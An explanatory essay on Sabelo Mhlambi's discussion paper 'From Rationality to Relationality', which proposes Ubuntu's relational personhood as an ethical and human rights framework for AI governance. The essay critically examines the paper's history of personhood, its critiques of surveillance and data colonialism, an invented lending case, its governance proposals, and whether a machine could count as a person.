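# Sabelo Mhlambi's "From Rationality to Relationality": Ubuntu as a Framework for AI Governance

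## The paper, its author and the idea of Ubuntu

*From Rationality to Relationality* is a discussion paper by Sabelo Mhlambi, a Zimbabwean computer scientist who works in the United States. The Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School, published it in 2020, with a title page dated 8 July. Mhlambi was a Technology and Human Rights Fellow at the centre from 2018 to 2020. In the paper, he proposes Ubuntu as an ethical and human rights framework for governing AI. Ubuntu is a southern African philosophy that holds that a person becomes a person through other persons.

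Mhlambi argues that artificial intelligence has inherited a Western idea of the person as a rational individual, along with the exclusions that Western societies long used that idea to justify. In Ubuntu, personhood rests on relations between people. Mhlambi therefore sees the harms of automated decision-making systems (software that makes or steers decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or where police patrol) as violations of personhood in the Ubuntu sense.

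The first sentence follows the abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, where Mhlambi writes that the development of AI "has depended on the traditional Western view of personhood as rationality". The second follows a short notice, also titled *From Rationality to Relationality*, from the Berkman Klein Center, another Harvard institute where Mhlambi was a fellow. The notice describes the harms as "in essence violations of ubuntu's relational personhood".

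Mhlambi's paper is a discussion paper, which a research centre issues itself to present an argument to scholars and policymakers during an ongoing debate. Unlike a journal article, a discussion paper usually reaches readers without outside review. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, a digest written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute ten days after the paper's date, describes a historical account of how reason became the mark of a person in Western thought, followed by a reading of Ubuntu and cases such as predictive policing. Readers can check whether the history is accurate and whether the conclusions follow from it. Because Mhlambi ran no experiment, the paper cannot show how often a given system harms people, or whether a system designed on Ubuntu's terms would harm fewer people.

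### Mhlambi's work before and after the paper

In 2019, a year before the paper, Mhlambi spoke at the world congress of the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA), where he drew from Ubuntu a set of guidelines for building tools that safeguard society. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ethical Implications of AI and Ubuntu as an Intervention* quotes his premise: "Humans are interconnected and there must be processes of cooperation and collaboration". The aim was social harmony. He also said that as AI takes over more human action, society needs standards that protect its wellbeing. He was already emphasizing relations and believed that an African ethic could yield working rules for software.

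In May 2020 the writer David Weinberger interviewed Mhlambi for People + AI Research, a group at Google. In his best-known remark from that conversation, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* reproduces, Mhlambi said that Ubuntu is committed to equity and empowerment, and that a process that looks for fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow". He did not mind this, and said developers should attend to the dignity of everyone their system affects, even if that takes longer.

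The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020) summarises the interview at more length. According to its summary, personhood was already central to Mhlambi's argument. He contrasted Ubuntu, as "an alternative conception of personhood", with a Western outlook in which developers build AI for efficiency and so reinforce imbalances of power. Developers usually look for a ground truth, a set of answers that a system can treat as correct. Mhlambi wanted them to base a system's purpose on the values of the community that will live with it, and companies to see themselves as members of that community, accountable to it.

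The summary also gives two political examples. One is Rwanda after the genocide, where perpetrators returned to live beside people they had hurt. The other is South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. According to the Institute, the commission forgave offenders and took them back into society, which helped the country heal more quickly. This account is generous, since the commission gave amnesty only to applicants who fully disclosed politically motivated crimes, and the Institute offers no comparison for judging how quickly the country healed. The example still shows clearly enough what restorative justice means to Mhlambi.

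Neither the notice of the talk nor the summary of the interview mentions colonial rule or the thinkers who tied full personhood to reason, though Mhlambi built the July paper on both. He may well have worked out this history by the time of the interview in May, since the paper came only two months later.

By February 2021 Mhlambi had a fellowship at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab and had founded Bantucracy, a technology and policy company devoted to Ubuntu ethics, according to *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*, a BU Today interview he gave before a lecture at Boston University. A Rutgers seminar notice from the same month lists more technical projects: language models for African languages, web platforms that decentralise data, and an open-source library for networks that work offline.

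Mhlambi's language work has gone furthest. In January 2021 he released a free spellchecker and an Android keyboard, Bhala, for six Bantu languages that about 150 million people use, as Synapse's *Bantu language spellchecker, Android keyboard launched* (2021) reported. Phone makers already offered Shona, Ndebele and Xhosa, but with weak dictionaries and poor word prediction, according to Techzim's *African language app Bhala is looking to be more than just a keyboard* (2021). ITWeb wrote that Mhlambi first thought of a language-learning app but decided a keyboard would be a more powerful tool, and that he began with isiZulu and northern isiNdebele because he speaks them and could check the quality himself. In a thread that Synapse quoted, he explained the project in terms that echo the paper's subtitle, saying that the right to one's culture, language and customs "is a fundamental human right".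 His profile at the Berkman Klein Center adds that his work has informed advice to African governments on AI policy, but does not name the governments.

### What Ubuntu means

Some readers will know the word "Ubuntu" from the Linux operating system, which took the name in 2004. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane objects to this use in the thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), arguing that it has obscured the word's centuries-old meaning.

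Writers usually explain the older meaning with the saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons", from the Nguni languages, which include isiZulu, isiXhosa and isiNdebele. Steyn and Msweli (2026), in *Towards a Comprehensive and Inclusive Definition of Ubuntu*, drew on fifty much-cited works and found only small differences in the translation. One version they cite, "a person depends on others to be a person", gives the others a more active part. Sotho speakers have the same saying, *motho ke motho ka batho*.

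The saying is built on one root, *-ntu*, with changing prefixes. *Umuntu* is one person, *abantu* are people, and *ubuntu* is the abstract noun, or "humanness" in plain English. In Wright's summary, Mhlambi reads more into the parts, taking "ubu" to stand for "a state of being and becoming" and "ntu" for a continuous being or becoming a person. Accel AI's *Introduction to Ubuntu Collectivism Theory Applied to AI Ethics* (2022), another account of the paper with page references, reports that he adds that this becoming is "oriented towards cosmic unity and creative purpose". He told BU Today that Ubuntu "literally means" *becoming a person*.

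"Literally" is a little strong, since the philosopher Thaddeus Metz translates the word literally as "humanness". But Mogobe Ramose, another philosopher whom Steyn and Msweli discuss, also understands the word as involving a process, as Mhlambi does. Ramose takes humanness to be both a condition of being and a state of becoming, so he refuses to call Ubuntu humanism, because any "-ism" would suggest something finished.

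In Ubuntu, people become persons in a moral sense by treating others well, and they can fail at it. Speaking of becoming a person sounds odd in English because every human being is already a person in the biological sense, whatever they do. Everyday speech in the Nguni languages marks the difference. Someone who acts ethically is *unoBuntu*, "has Ubuntu", as Accel AI explains, while someone distant and unhelpful lacks it. Wright's summary includes a harsher judgement, *akumu-Ntu lowo*, "not a person", for someone whose conduct has damaged the community's progress, its harmony or human dignity. Someone judged this way is still human and can regain moral personhood.

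That last point makes the idea less severe than it first sounds. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Mhlambi said in the Weinberger interview that Ubuntu puts no one beyond redemption. Mnyaka and Motlhabi, cited in Steyn and Msweli's review, go further and hold that people qualify for respect, food and protection merely by being human, so on their view someone of bad character would still qualify for all three.

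This is one of several ways of understanding Ubuntu. In *What is Ubuntu?*, Christian Gade sorts the answers that South Africans of African descent give to that question into two groups. Some describe ubuntu as a moral quality of a person, while others describe it as a philosophy, an ethic or a worldview according to which people are interconnected. Mhlambi uses the word in both senses, as a quality that a person can have or lack and as a body of thought that can be applied to software.

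Gade also traced the word through written sources. It had appeared by 1846, and until 1950 writers always defined it as a human quality. The broader definitions came in the second half of the twentieth century. Writers first explained ubuntu using the saying about persons between 1993 and 1995, as apartheid, South Africa's system of white minority rule and racial separation, was ending. Politicians, clergy and scholars were then looking for an African foundation on which to rebuild the country, and they took up Ubuntu enthusiastically. Two critics, Matolino and Kwindingwi, later described its promotion in those years as aggressive.

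Mhlambi told BU Today that many African peoples had developed the philosophy over thousands of years, though other scholars dispute how much of the continent it covers. Gade's dates neither support nor refute his claim about its age, because a community can live by an idea long before anyone prints a definition of it. The philosopher Leonhard Praeg writes *ubuntu*, with a small letter, for the everyday way of living together that existed before colonial rule, and *Ubuntu*, with a capital, for the modern philosophical interpretation of that life. Mhlambi's framework for AI uses the modern interpretation, however old the way of living may be.

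Eliastam, one of the writers in Steyn and Msweli's survey, finds the concept of Ubuntu vague and open to abuse, and others find the literature confusing. Steyn and Msweli tried to settle its meaning by counting the words that authors attach to it. The most common were "compassion" (fifteen appearances), "caring" (nine) and "respect" (seven). The method is rough, because they counted within their own write-up, where several authors appear twice, and the result is warmer and less philosophical than Mhlambi's account. *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence* (Segun, 2024) is a better guide for his purposes. It identifies two values that nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics prize: a communal life grounded in relations, and a dignity grounded in personhood as a moral standard. Mhlambi's argument relies on both, and much less on the other ideas associated with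 Ubuntu.

### Two ideas of a person

Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who chaired the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, explained Ubuntu in 1999 by contrasting the saying "a person is a person through other persons" with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Mhlambi's title draws the same contrast.

Rationalist personhood is the view that an individual's capacity to reason makes them a person. Its most influential modern form comes from Immanuel Kant. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist, describes in *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) how human rights thinking took from Kant the idea that people have dignity because they can govern themselves. Relational personhood is the view that someone is or becomes a person through relations with others. Mhlambi told BU Today, "It's through our harmonious relationships with others that we become people". He included relationships with nature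 as well as with community and society.

A proverb that Accel AI takes from the paper illustrates the difference between the rationalist and relational views of personhood. *Wadlula ngendl'isakhiwa kayibeka qaza* means that someone went past a hut while others were building it, without tying a single knot. Suppose a man on his way to market sees neighbours putting up a house, works out that stopping would lose him an hour's trade, and walks on. On the rationalist view, he is still fully a person because he weighed his reasons and chose. One may still blame him, and a follower of Kant might well say he neglected a duty to help, but this does not affect his status as a person. On the relational view, joining in, even just to tie one knot, is part of how he becomes a person, so by walking past he has fallen short of being one.

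Relational views differ on whether what is special about human beings depends on how they act, and this difference will matter for AI. Metz, whose work Dignum draws on, locates what is special in the *capacity* for harmonious relationships. Human beings have this capacity from birth, so the man on the road has it whether he stops or not, much as he has the capacity to reason. Mhlambi, as Wright reports him, treats personhood as something people achieve and keep up by acting on the commitment to others, so the man can lose it.

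Mhlambi keeps a place for reason. In a sentence from the paper's third page, quoted by Accel AI, he calls it "a result of interconnected consistent formal systems". In logic, a formal system is a set of starting assumptions with rules for drawing conclusions from them, and it is consistent if it never yields a contradiction. Mhlambi seems to mean that no single mind reasons well as a closed system of this kind, and that people become rational through their connections with other reasoners. "Rationality is thus a product of relationality", he concludes.

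## How the paper traces AI's harms to the idea of the rational individual

Mhlambi argues that Western thinkers made rationality the mark of a person, and that their societies then used this standard to deny full personhood to women and to colonised and enslaved people. Those exclusions shaped markets, states and social hierarchies, which in turn shape the data that AI systems learn from and how companies design and use the systems. In Mhlambi's account, people overlook this history's influence on AI systems because the machines look rational.

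### From a definition of the person to a biased machine

Well-known passages in Western philosophy support the start of this account. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that a slave has no power of deliberation at all, and that a woman has it but without authority. In 1797, Kant classed women, servants and apprentices as "passive" citizens, who could not vote, because they depended on other people for their living. He added that they kept their freedom and equality as human beings. Ubuntu, by contrast, holds that people become persons through others.

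In the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, Mhlambi follows the exclusions into three kinds of institution. He regards capitalism's free markets as "built on colonialism's forced markets". In southern Africa, for instance, colonial governments taxed huts in cash, which pushed families into sending someone out to work for wages. He argues that, in politics, colonisers imposed modern individualism through coloniality, the patterns of power and knowledge that began under colonial rule and outlast it. He also treats racism and sexism as institutions, rooted in the reasons Enlightenment writers gave for excluding some people from economic and political life.

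Software can reproduce an old hierarchy without anyone intending it. Suppose police have patrolled one neighbourhood heavily for decades. They will have recorded more offences there, including minor ones that would have gone unnoticed elsewhere. A model trained on these records predicts more crime in that neighbourhood, so officers return and record still more. Mhlambi calls this kind of learning an "uncritical imitation" of discriminatory patterns. Because the prediction comes from a computer, it looks like a neutral calculation, and few people ask how the records came about. He told BU Today that unless people examine the historic inequalities that persist, AI systems "will always reproduce the inequities".

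### Surveillance capitalism and data colonialism

Mhlambi applies the argument to two present-day practices. One is surveillance capitalism, an economic model in which companies record people's behaviour to predict and influence it for profit. The scholar Shoshana Zuboff made the term famous. A video app, for instance, can log how long someone watches each clip, work out what will hold their attention longest, and sell that attention to advertisers. According to Wright, Mhlambi objects that companies reduce people to data points and treat them as separate from their communities, which weakens both the people and the communities. Mhlambi also considers the loss of privacy an injury to human dignity.

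Wright's example is predictive policing, which fits the label imperfectly because police forces do not patrol for profit, even if their software suppliers seek profit. The complaint about isolation also looks too simple here, because predictive systems rarely assess a person alone. They score people by their resemblance to others, and many policing systems score places instead of individuals. Both kinds of system leave out the relationships that people would recognise as their own, such as who looks after whom and who would vouch for whom. Mhlambi's objection is stronger when aimed at this omission, because software can miss these relationships even when it links a person statistically to thousands of strangers.

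Data colonialism is the claim that taking data from people for profit continues colonial extraction in a new form. Couldry and Mejias (2022), in *The Decolonial Turn in Data and Technology Research*, write that their version, like Zuboff's work, emphasizes continuous extraction. They add a longer history, and say the main advantage of a decolonial approach is that it shows the continuities between colonialism and capitalism. Jooste, in *Surveillance capitalism as white world-making*, connects the two ideas through race, arguing that the surveillance business is closely tied to a project of making the world white.

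Mhlambi compares the present with industrial Britain. The industrial revolution left Britain needing new markets, and colonisers in southern Africa created a demand for technology there and justified this in the name of progress. According to Wright, Mhlambi sees technology firms doing something similar today. The technological revolution has created a surplus of data and a need for new data markets, and companies seek more data for their algorithms in the name of computing.

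The two cases are most alike in their justification, since in both an outside power presents its own commercial need as a benefit to everyone. The economics match less well, because Britain wanted buyers for its goods, while an AI company looking for data wants a raw material. Colonial cotton or minerals would be a better parallel. In *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022) similarly compare the slave trade, which fed expanding European markets, with today's use of Congolese cobalt in computer chips and African data in training algorithms. They also note that governments drove the older colonialism, while corporations drive the new one.

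Data also differs from land in that a company can copy someone's records without removing the originals, whereas a settler who takes a field leaves its owner without it. The person whose records are copied loses control over how others use them, as well as any share of the profit. These losses are real, but comparing them to colonial conquest can make them sound more like dispossession than they are.

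### The five critiques

Wright mentions five critiques of AI in Mhlambi's paper without listing them. A list that Gondwe (2023), in *AI, Journalism, and the Ubuntu Robot in Africa*, used for interviews with 43 journalists in five sub-Saharan countries is probably the same one. Gondwe's abstract does not credit Mhlambi, but it sets out five "core critiques of AI" within an Ubuntu framework, and they fit his argument closely:

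1. Designers of automated decision-making systems exclude marginalised communities.
2. Developers select data in biased ways.
3. They fail to recognise that society is interconnected.
4. Companies turn people's digital selves into commodities.
5. Data ends up centralised in few hands.

Wright's summary helps explain the first item. Large technology companies misunderstand the experience of marginalised groups because those groups have too little representation in them. The policing example illustrates biased data, and the last two items correspond to surveillance capitalism and data colonialism. A loan decision illustrates interconnection. When a bank refuses someone a loan, the refusal also affects the family that was counting on the money and the people the applicant would have hired. A system that scores only the applicant's chance of repaying does not account for them.

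Only the critique about interconnection directly challenges the rationalist idea of a person. A follower of Kant could accept the other four, and would especially object to turning people into commodities, since Kant held that people have a dignity rather than a price. People can therefore recognise and oppose most of the listed harms without giving up the rationalist idea of a person. Mhlambi needs the chain to show that this idea lies behind the harms.

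### Testing the chain

The historical claim that Western societies used rationality to exclude people is sound, as Aristotle's remarks alone suggest, but rationality was never the only ground for exclusion. Slaveholders also appealed to scripture and ancestry, and Britain denied the vote to many poor men whose ability to reason few people doubted.

A rationalist can accept all of this and reply that the exclusions misapplied a universal standard. If the capacity to reason makes someone a person, then women and enslaved people were always persons, and those who denied it were wrong about the facts. The remedy for two thousand years of exclusion would then be to apply the standard honestly. Critics of the exclusions often argued this way, as Mary Wollstonecraft did in 1792, when she based her case for women's education on women having the same reason as men.

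One answer open to Mhlambi is that somebody has to judge who is rational, and in practice the judges were the people who gained from counting few others as rational. They could also dismiss any protest as further proof that the protesters were irrational, which made the error very hard to correct. This is a serious point about power, but it applies to any standard that people have to meet, including a relational one. If a community decides who has fallen short of personhood, its leading members can abuse that judgement too.

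The standard of rationality also leaves out some people even when applied honestly, such as infants and adults with severe cognitive disabilities. Rationalists usually respond that these people belong to a rational species, or that they have a capacity they cannot yet use. Both responses stretch the original idea. But Mhlambi's own account does not obviously do better, because achieving personhood by serving others requires the ability to serve them.

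Mhlambi's best answer is that even if everyone counts as a rational individual, that description may still omit much of what makes them who they are. Applying the rationalist standard more fairly would not meet this objection. He developed the idea with the philosopher Simona Tiribelli in 2023. As quoted in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024), they argue that the usual Western idea of autonomy ignores "social aspects that constitute an individual" and shape the ability to make decisions.

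So a rationalist view need not exclude anyone its defenders want to include, apart from the hard cases of infancy and disability. But it lends itself to exclusion and can overlook harms to relationships. Mhlambi writes in the abstract that rationality as the essence of personhood "has always been marked by" exclusions. He is describing its history there, and does not claim that the exclusions were inevitable.

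The causal claim is the hardest to establish, because AI's harms can be explained without a theory of the person. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority, but the gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. The minority fares worse on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. The algorithm predicts repayment accurately but still adds to racial inequality in wealth. Unequal data and the bank's interest in being repaid are enough to explain this result, whatever its programmers believe about reason.

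Profit also explains harms that seem contradictory. Data colonialism is a complaint that companies take too much from people. Gwagwa and colleagues describe the "discounted", people who appear in databases but whom companies and governments ignore because they have too little money. A firm that seeks revenue will watch some people closely and neglect others. The idea of the rational individual does not predict who will be watched and who will be neglected.

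Mhlambi can reply that rationalism is an earlier cause than profit and biased data, since it helped to produce the markets and hierarchies behind both. This may be true, but the timing makes it difficult to prove. Portuguese traders were bringing enslaved Africans to Europe in the 1440s, nearly two centuries before Descartes published "I think, therefore I am". Aristotle's views were much older, and later defenders of conquest did cite them, but philosophers may often have justified exploitation that others had begun for money. Justifying a practice can help it last, which would make rationalism a contributing cause, though it is unclear how large a one.

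Relational ideas do not seem to be enough to prevent the harms, either. Philosophers often describe China's Confucian tradition as relational, yet the Chinese government has built one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems. One country is limited evidence, especially since its technology firms developed within a global market, but a society evidently can value relationships and still watch its people closely.

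The idea of the individual contributes to harm more directly through today's rules on consent, and showing this does not require tracing a history back to the Enlightenment. Companies commonly ask each user for permission and treat a click as sufficient. But a woman who uploads her DNA to a genealogy site also reveals a good deal about her brother, who may never have agreed. Asking him too would make the choice a family decision, which is close to what a relational view recommends.

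Mhlambi himself often blames money and power. In an essay quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2019), he called a society unethical if "capital and business matter more than human lives". He later told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that technology monopolies make people dependent on their products and leave them little control over their own futures. These explanations are compatible with his account of personhood, but they have more direct evidence and would hold even if his history of philosophy were wrong.

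### Birhane's relational ethics and a reply

Birhane, the cognitive scientist who objected to the software company's use of the word "Ubuntu", reached a similar position with a shorter argument. In *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), she starts from research on how machine learning automates historical patterns of discrimination, especially against marginalised communities. She argues that engineers package complex and changing social problems as mathematical ones. She proposes moving from rational to relational ethics. In *Automating Ambiguity*, she explains that this means grounding ideas such as justice, bias and fairness in context and history.

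Birhane and Mhlambi both draw on Ubuntu, and they agree that appearing objective protects harmful systems from criticism. Bayrau and Chinganga, who introduced Birhane's article to readers of a Stanford journal, opened with a quotation from Mhlambi, who calls technology "a window into the ethics and values of the powerful".

Mhlambi has to prove more than Birhane does. Ubuntu is his framework, and his case depends on a history of personhood. Birhane treats Ubuntu as one example of relational thinking, and she can show that a hiring model repeats past discrimination without settling what Enlightenment philosophers did to cause it. But she goes further than he does on the place of reason, calling for the "supremacy of relationality", while he keeps rationality as something that relationships produce.

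In *Against Relationality*, St. Johns begins responding to Birhane by placing her in a tradition of protest. St. Johns writes that social critics have for over a century deplored the West's transformation into a mechanised and mathematical society, where people increasingly judge values by numbers and neglect spiritual fulfilment. Mhlambi's complaint about reducing people to data points belongs to the same tradition.

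This ancestry creates a problem for both Birhane and Mhlambi. If Western critics have attacked the dominance of calculation for so long, then "Western thought" is not one rationalist tradition, and some of the ideas that can be used to oppose rationalism are Western too. For example, philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon and Stephen Darwall explain moral responsibility through what people owe to one another. The problem is greater for Mhlambi because he traces AI's harms to "the traditional Western view of personhood". He would have to explain why that view shaped the industry when rival Western views did not. Birhane can more easily leave the question to historians, since her case against a discriminatory system rests mainly on what it does to people now.

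## How relational personhood would judge and govern AI

Someone who doubts Mhlambi's history of the rational individual could still accept the standard he proposes instead. In Wright's summary, whether someone is judged "not a person" depends on how their conduct affects social progress, social harmony and human dignity.

Wright cites pages of the paper for the meaning of the word Ubuntu but not for the three values, which Wright does not define. A plausible reading is that progress means a community becoming better able to meet its members' needs, harmony means trust and cooperation among them, and dignity means each member's worth.

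On this view, harmful surveillance affects the personhood of both the people watched and those who watch them. The people watched have done nothing wrong, but a system that isolates them from their community takes away part of what they need to flourish as persons. Those who run the system fall short of personhood themselves because they have damaged the community. A biased decision that marginalizes a group has the same two effects.

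Mhlambi also treats responsibility as shared. According to Accel AI, which cites pages 15 and 16, the paper holds that an individual's successes and failures belong equally to the community. This suits automated systems because many people each contribute a little to them, though sharing a fault also makes it easy for each person to disown it.

Accel AI also lists Mhlambi's five critiques of automated decision-making systems, with a page reference. Its list matches Gondwe's, except that it has imbalances of power that the systems make worse in place of the failure to recognise that society is interconnected. If Accel AI's version is right, a follower of Kant could accept all five critiques, and interconnection would be Mhlambi's explanation of why these things are wrong.

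### An invented lending case

In this invented example, a lender uses software to decide who gets a small-business loan. One hundred people apply from each of two neighbourhoods, Hilltop and Riverside, and every applicant ticks a box that lets the software use their financial records. For a trial year, the lender approves everyone to see how accurate the software's predictions are.

| | Hilltop | Riverside |
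|---|---|---|
| Predicted to repay | 80 | 20 |
| Of these, repaid | 72 | 18 |
| Predicted to default | 20 | 80 |
| Of these, defaulted | 18 | 72 |
| Correct predictions out of 100 | 90 | 90 |

The software is acceptable if judged by individual accuracy and consent, because it is right about 90 people in each neighbourhood and all of them agreed to its use. The lender therefore starts refusing anyone the software predicts will default.

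Someone who cares only about individuals could still object. The software would have refused eight of the 26 people who repaid in Riverside, but only two of the 74 who repaid in Hilltop. A creditworthy applicant from Riverside is far more likely to be refused, which is unfair on many ordinary views of equal treatment.

Under the three values, the software's effects on people who never applied for a loan also matter. If every business that repays its loan hires two neighbours, Hilltop gains 144 jobs and Riverside gains 36. With fewer wages coming in, Riverside's financial records look worse the next year and the software approves fewer people there, so the neighbourhood falls behind on social progress.

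Suppose the software also gives a lower score to anyone who shares an address with a person in debt. Families then have a new reason to make an indebted brother move out. The address rule may well make the predictions more accurate, which counts in its favour on the individual test, but it damages social harmony. The two approaches differ most clearly here. Both would probably object on grounds of dignity if the lender refused people without giving a reason or allowing an appeal.

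It is harder to say what the lender should do instead. If it approved all 80 Riverside applicants the software would refuse, 72 would be left with debts they could not repay. Suppose it offers 20 of the 80 loans through groups of neighbours who guarantee one another's debts, and 14 repay. To cover its losses, the lender raises everyone's interest rate from 10 to 12 per cent. Riverside gains some businesses, but Hilltop's borrowers pay more, and neighbours learn about each other's finances and may turn against anyone who defaults.

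Social progress in Riverside favours the plan, dignity may count against it, and harmony could count for or against it. Wright calls the three values interdependent and doesn't rank them, so the relational test doesn't settle the decision. Mhlambi would probably ask both neighbourhoods to seek consensus, in keeping with his defence of slow development. That would give them a fair way to discuss the plan, but if Hilltop said no, the lender would still have to decide.

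### The governance proposals

Accel AI takes eight proposals from page 25 of the paper. In two of them, Mhlambi wants the most disenfranchised people to take part in building technology from the start, and to have funding and access to learn technical skills. Under these proposals, Riverside's residents could have objected to the address rule before the lender adopted it.

Mhlambi wants the data behind automated systems to serve the public good and to be publicly available in ways that protect privacy and promote society's wellbeing. He would also treat a community's data as intellectual property that the community could license to online platforms or withdraw from them.

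The licensing proposal departs furthest from ordinary consent. In the lending case, each applicant signs alone, but their records help train software that will be used to assess their neighbours. If Riverside controlled its records collectively, it could threaten to withdraw them all, giving it bargaining power that no single applicant has. But an applicant with an excellent record might want the lender to see it, and could lose a loan if the community refused.

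Mhlambi also wants users to directly shape how they receive recommendations, such as suggested videos, and companies to tailor those recommendations to agreed social ideals based on dignity and social cohesion. These aims can conflict. If a user asks for only furious political videos, the company can't follow both the user's wishes and the social ideals. Publishing data can similarly conflict with letting communities withhold it.

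The remaining proposal is to address the climate harm of the cloud computing on which automated systems rely. It fits the framework because the relationships Mhlambi describes extend beyond people. He writes that the "same harmonious relationship is replicated in larger and larger scales throughout the cosmos" (p. 14, quoted in Jecker, Atuire and Ajei, *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, 2022). He includes the ancestors in these relationships and sees the same pattern even in the layout of Nguni homesteads.

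A liberal could support most of these proposals without accepting Ubuntu. The two that depend most on a relational view, community control of data and shared social ideals, are also the hardest to put into practice. Accel AI's list does not specify who may speak for a community or how its members would agree on ideals. In Riverside, a council, a church and a savings club might all claim to represent the same people.

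According to Wright, the paper ends with a picture of an Ubuntu internet, which Wright does not describe. The proposals suggest an internet where communities control their own data and have a say in what platforms recommend. Mhlambi's later work on web platforms that decentralise data also suggests this.

### What protects a person whom the community condemns

Mhlambi calls Ubuntu an "ethical and human rights framework" in the subtitle. People normally have human rights whatever they have done, so a prisoner still has a right not to be tortured. If rights depend on personhood and a community can declare someone "not a person", the people most in need of protection could lose it.

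Software could make a community's judgement of a person last longer. Even after a village has forgiven a thief who has changed, as Mhlambi's view allows, every lender and employer who checks a database would still see the old judgement.

The obvious reply is that dignity is separate from moral achievement. Someone who behaves badly would then lose the praise implied by the word "person" but keep the dignity that protects every human being. Wright's summary partly supports this, since human dignity is one of the three values. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, whom Jecker and colleagues quote, likewise wrote that a human being who is not a person is still "acknowledged as a human being, not as a beast or a tree".

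Not all African philosophers draw the line so firmly. Jecker and colleagues report that on many African accounts, people's moral status itself falls when they fail in their relationships. Metz (2011), in *Ubuntu as a moral theory and human rights in South Africa*, notes that in ordinary speech southern Africans often call people who show little ubuntu "animals".

Metz makes this separation most carefully. He rejects the idea that dignity grows with a person's ubuntu, because a scoundrel has as much right to life as Nelson Mandela. He also argues that dignity can't come from actual relationships, because a peaceful person in solitary confinement would then have no dignity for the confinement to violate.

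Metz instead places dignity in the *capacity* for community, meaning the capacity to identify with others and to show solidarity with them. People identify with one another when they think of themselves as "we" and pursue shared ends. They show solidarity when they help one another for the other's sake. An anonymous donor shows solidarity without identifying with anyone, while workers and managers may identify with the same firm and care little for each other. Everyone whose capacity for both passes a threshold has equal dignity, including people who misuse that capacity.

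For Metz, a human rights violation is a serious degradation of a person's capacity for friendship. Slavery is one because the enslaver treats someone capable of friendship as a separate and inferior being. Freedom matters because people in a genuine community "come together, and stay together, of their own accord". Metz allows force against people only when it is necessary to protect or compensate the victims of their own comparable wrongdoing.

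Metz applies this rule to a 2002 judgment by South Africa's Constitutional Court. The court let police use deadly force against suspects who posed no further threat, if the suspects had probably committed a serious violent crime and officers could not otherwise arrest them. Metz argues that this violates human rights, because a past crime alone does not justify killing.

Metz does not discuss software, but his principle clearly rules out detaining a man only because predictive policing software found that he resembled past offenders. Police would be using force against someone who had not harmed anyone, which would be wrong even if the software were usually right. The principle is less decisive about extra patrols in a street, which are a milder imposition.

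Mhlambi would have to concede a good deal to adopt this solution. Dignity would rest on a capacity of the individual, much as it does for Kant, but the capacity would be for community rather than autonomy. Metz also admits that a few human beings lack this capacity, such as infants born without most of their brain, though he thinks they have moral status for other reasons. Personhood as something people must maintain would still describe good character, but it would no longer determine who has rights. Mhlambi should accept this, because a framework that lets a community cancel someone's basic protection is not a human rights framework in the usual sense.

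Even then, Metz's theory would not support all of the paper's proposals. He sets group rights aside and treats human rights as belonging to individuals, so a community's right to license its data would need a separate defence.

Some defenders of Ubuntu would rather drop the language of human rights. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu*, a working paper on principles that a UNESCO commission had proposed, Van Norren (2020) argues that Africans interpret rights and duties differently from Westerners. She replaces the commission's "human rights" with human relations, including those with past and future generations. This fits Mhlambi's emphasis on relationships better than Metz's theory does, but it offers less to someone when the people around them have turned against them.

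### Privacy inside the group

Van Norren has a similar difficulty with privacy. She writes that Ubuntu favours "transparency to group members, rather than individual privacy", and she applies this openness to medicine too. In a later version, *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (2022), she adds that Ubuntu calls for stronger protection of the group's privacy.

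In the lending case, this could mean letting Riverside's residents examine how the software treats them as a group and barring the lender from selling their records. Mhlambi could accept both rules, because when he calls the loss of privacy an injury to dignity, he is criticizing companies and police forces that watch a community from outside.

But people sometimes need privacy from their own group. A woman may be saving money to leave a violent husband, or a man may not have told his family that he has HIV. Openness within the family could endanger either of them, and keeping outsiders away from the family's data would not protect them. Van Norren lists respect for the autonomy of both the group and the individual as an Ubuntu principle, but does not say which prevails when they conflict.

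Metz's account of community suggests an answer. If people must stay together voluntarily, they need to be able to leave, and the woman can leave safely only if her savings remain secret. A relational view can therefore protect individual privacy for the sake of good relationships. It would let groups share information widely by default but give members a right to withhold what others could use to control them.

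### Could a machine be a person?

In his abstract, as reprinted by The Living Library, Mhlambi begins by asking what it means for machines to show human-like qualities. He places personhood at the centre of the quest for "an artificial or mechanical personhood". He can raise these questions without believing that a machine could be a person.

Wright goes further, writing that one would have to judge an AI's personhood by its service to the community, and that an AI would lose that status through harmful surveillance. Wright gives no page reference for this claim, which may be an inference from what Mhlambi says about people. None of the eight proposals depends on it. If a lender could blame its software for failing as a person, the people who chose to use the software might escape responsibility.

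Jecker and colleagues defend machine personhood directly, using two robots from novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is a loyal companion to a sick girl. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is sentient and brilliant at moral reasoning. He gives the money he earned for his owners to charity and reports one of them, Miranda, for lying in court to convict a man who had raped her friend.

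Jecker and colleagues conclude that Klara is a person and Adam is not. In their version of Ubuntu, personhood requires communing with others and having social virtues such as kindness and loyalty. Anyone with both is a person, with or without sentience. They also list rationality as necessary, since social virtues may depend on the ability to think, but intelligence alone makes no one a person. In their view humans still come first, other things being equal, so a rescuer who could save only one should choose the girl over Klara, but should choose Klara if the human were an unreformable Hitler.

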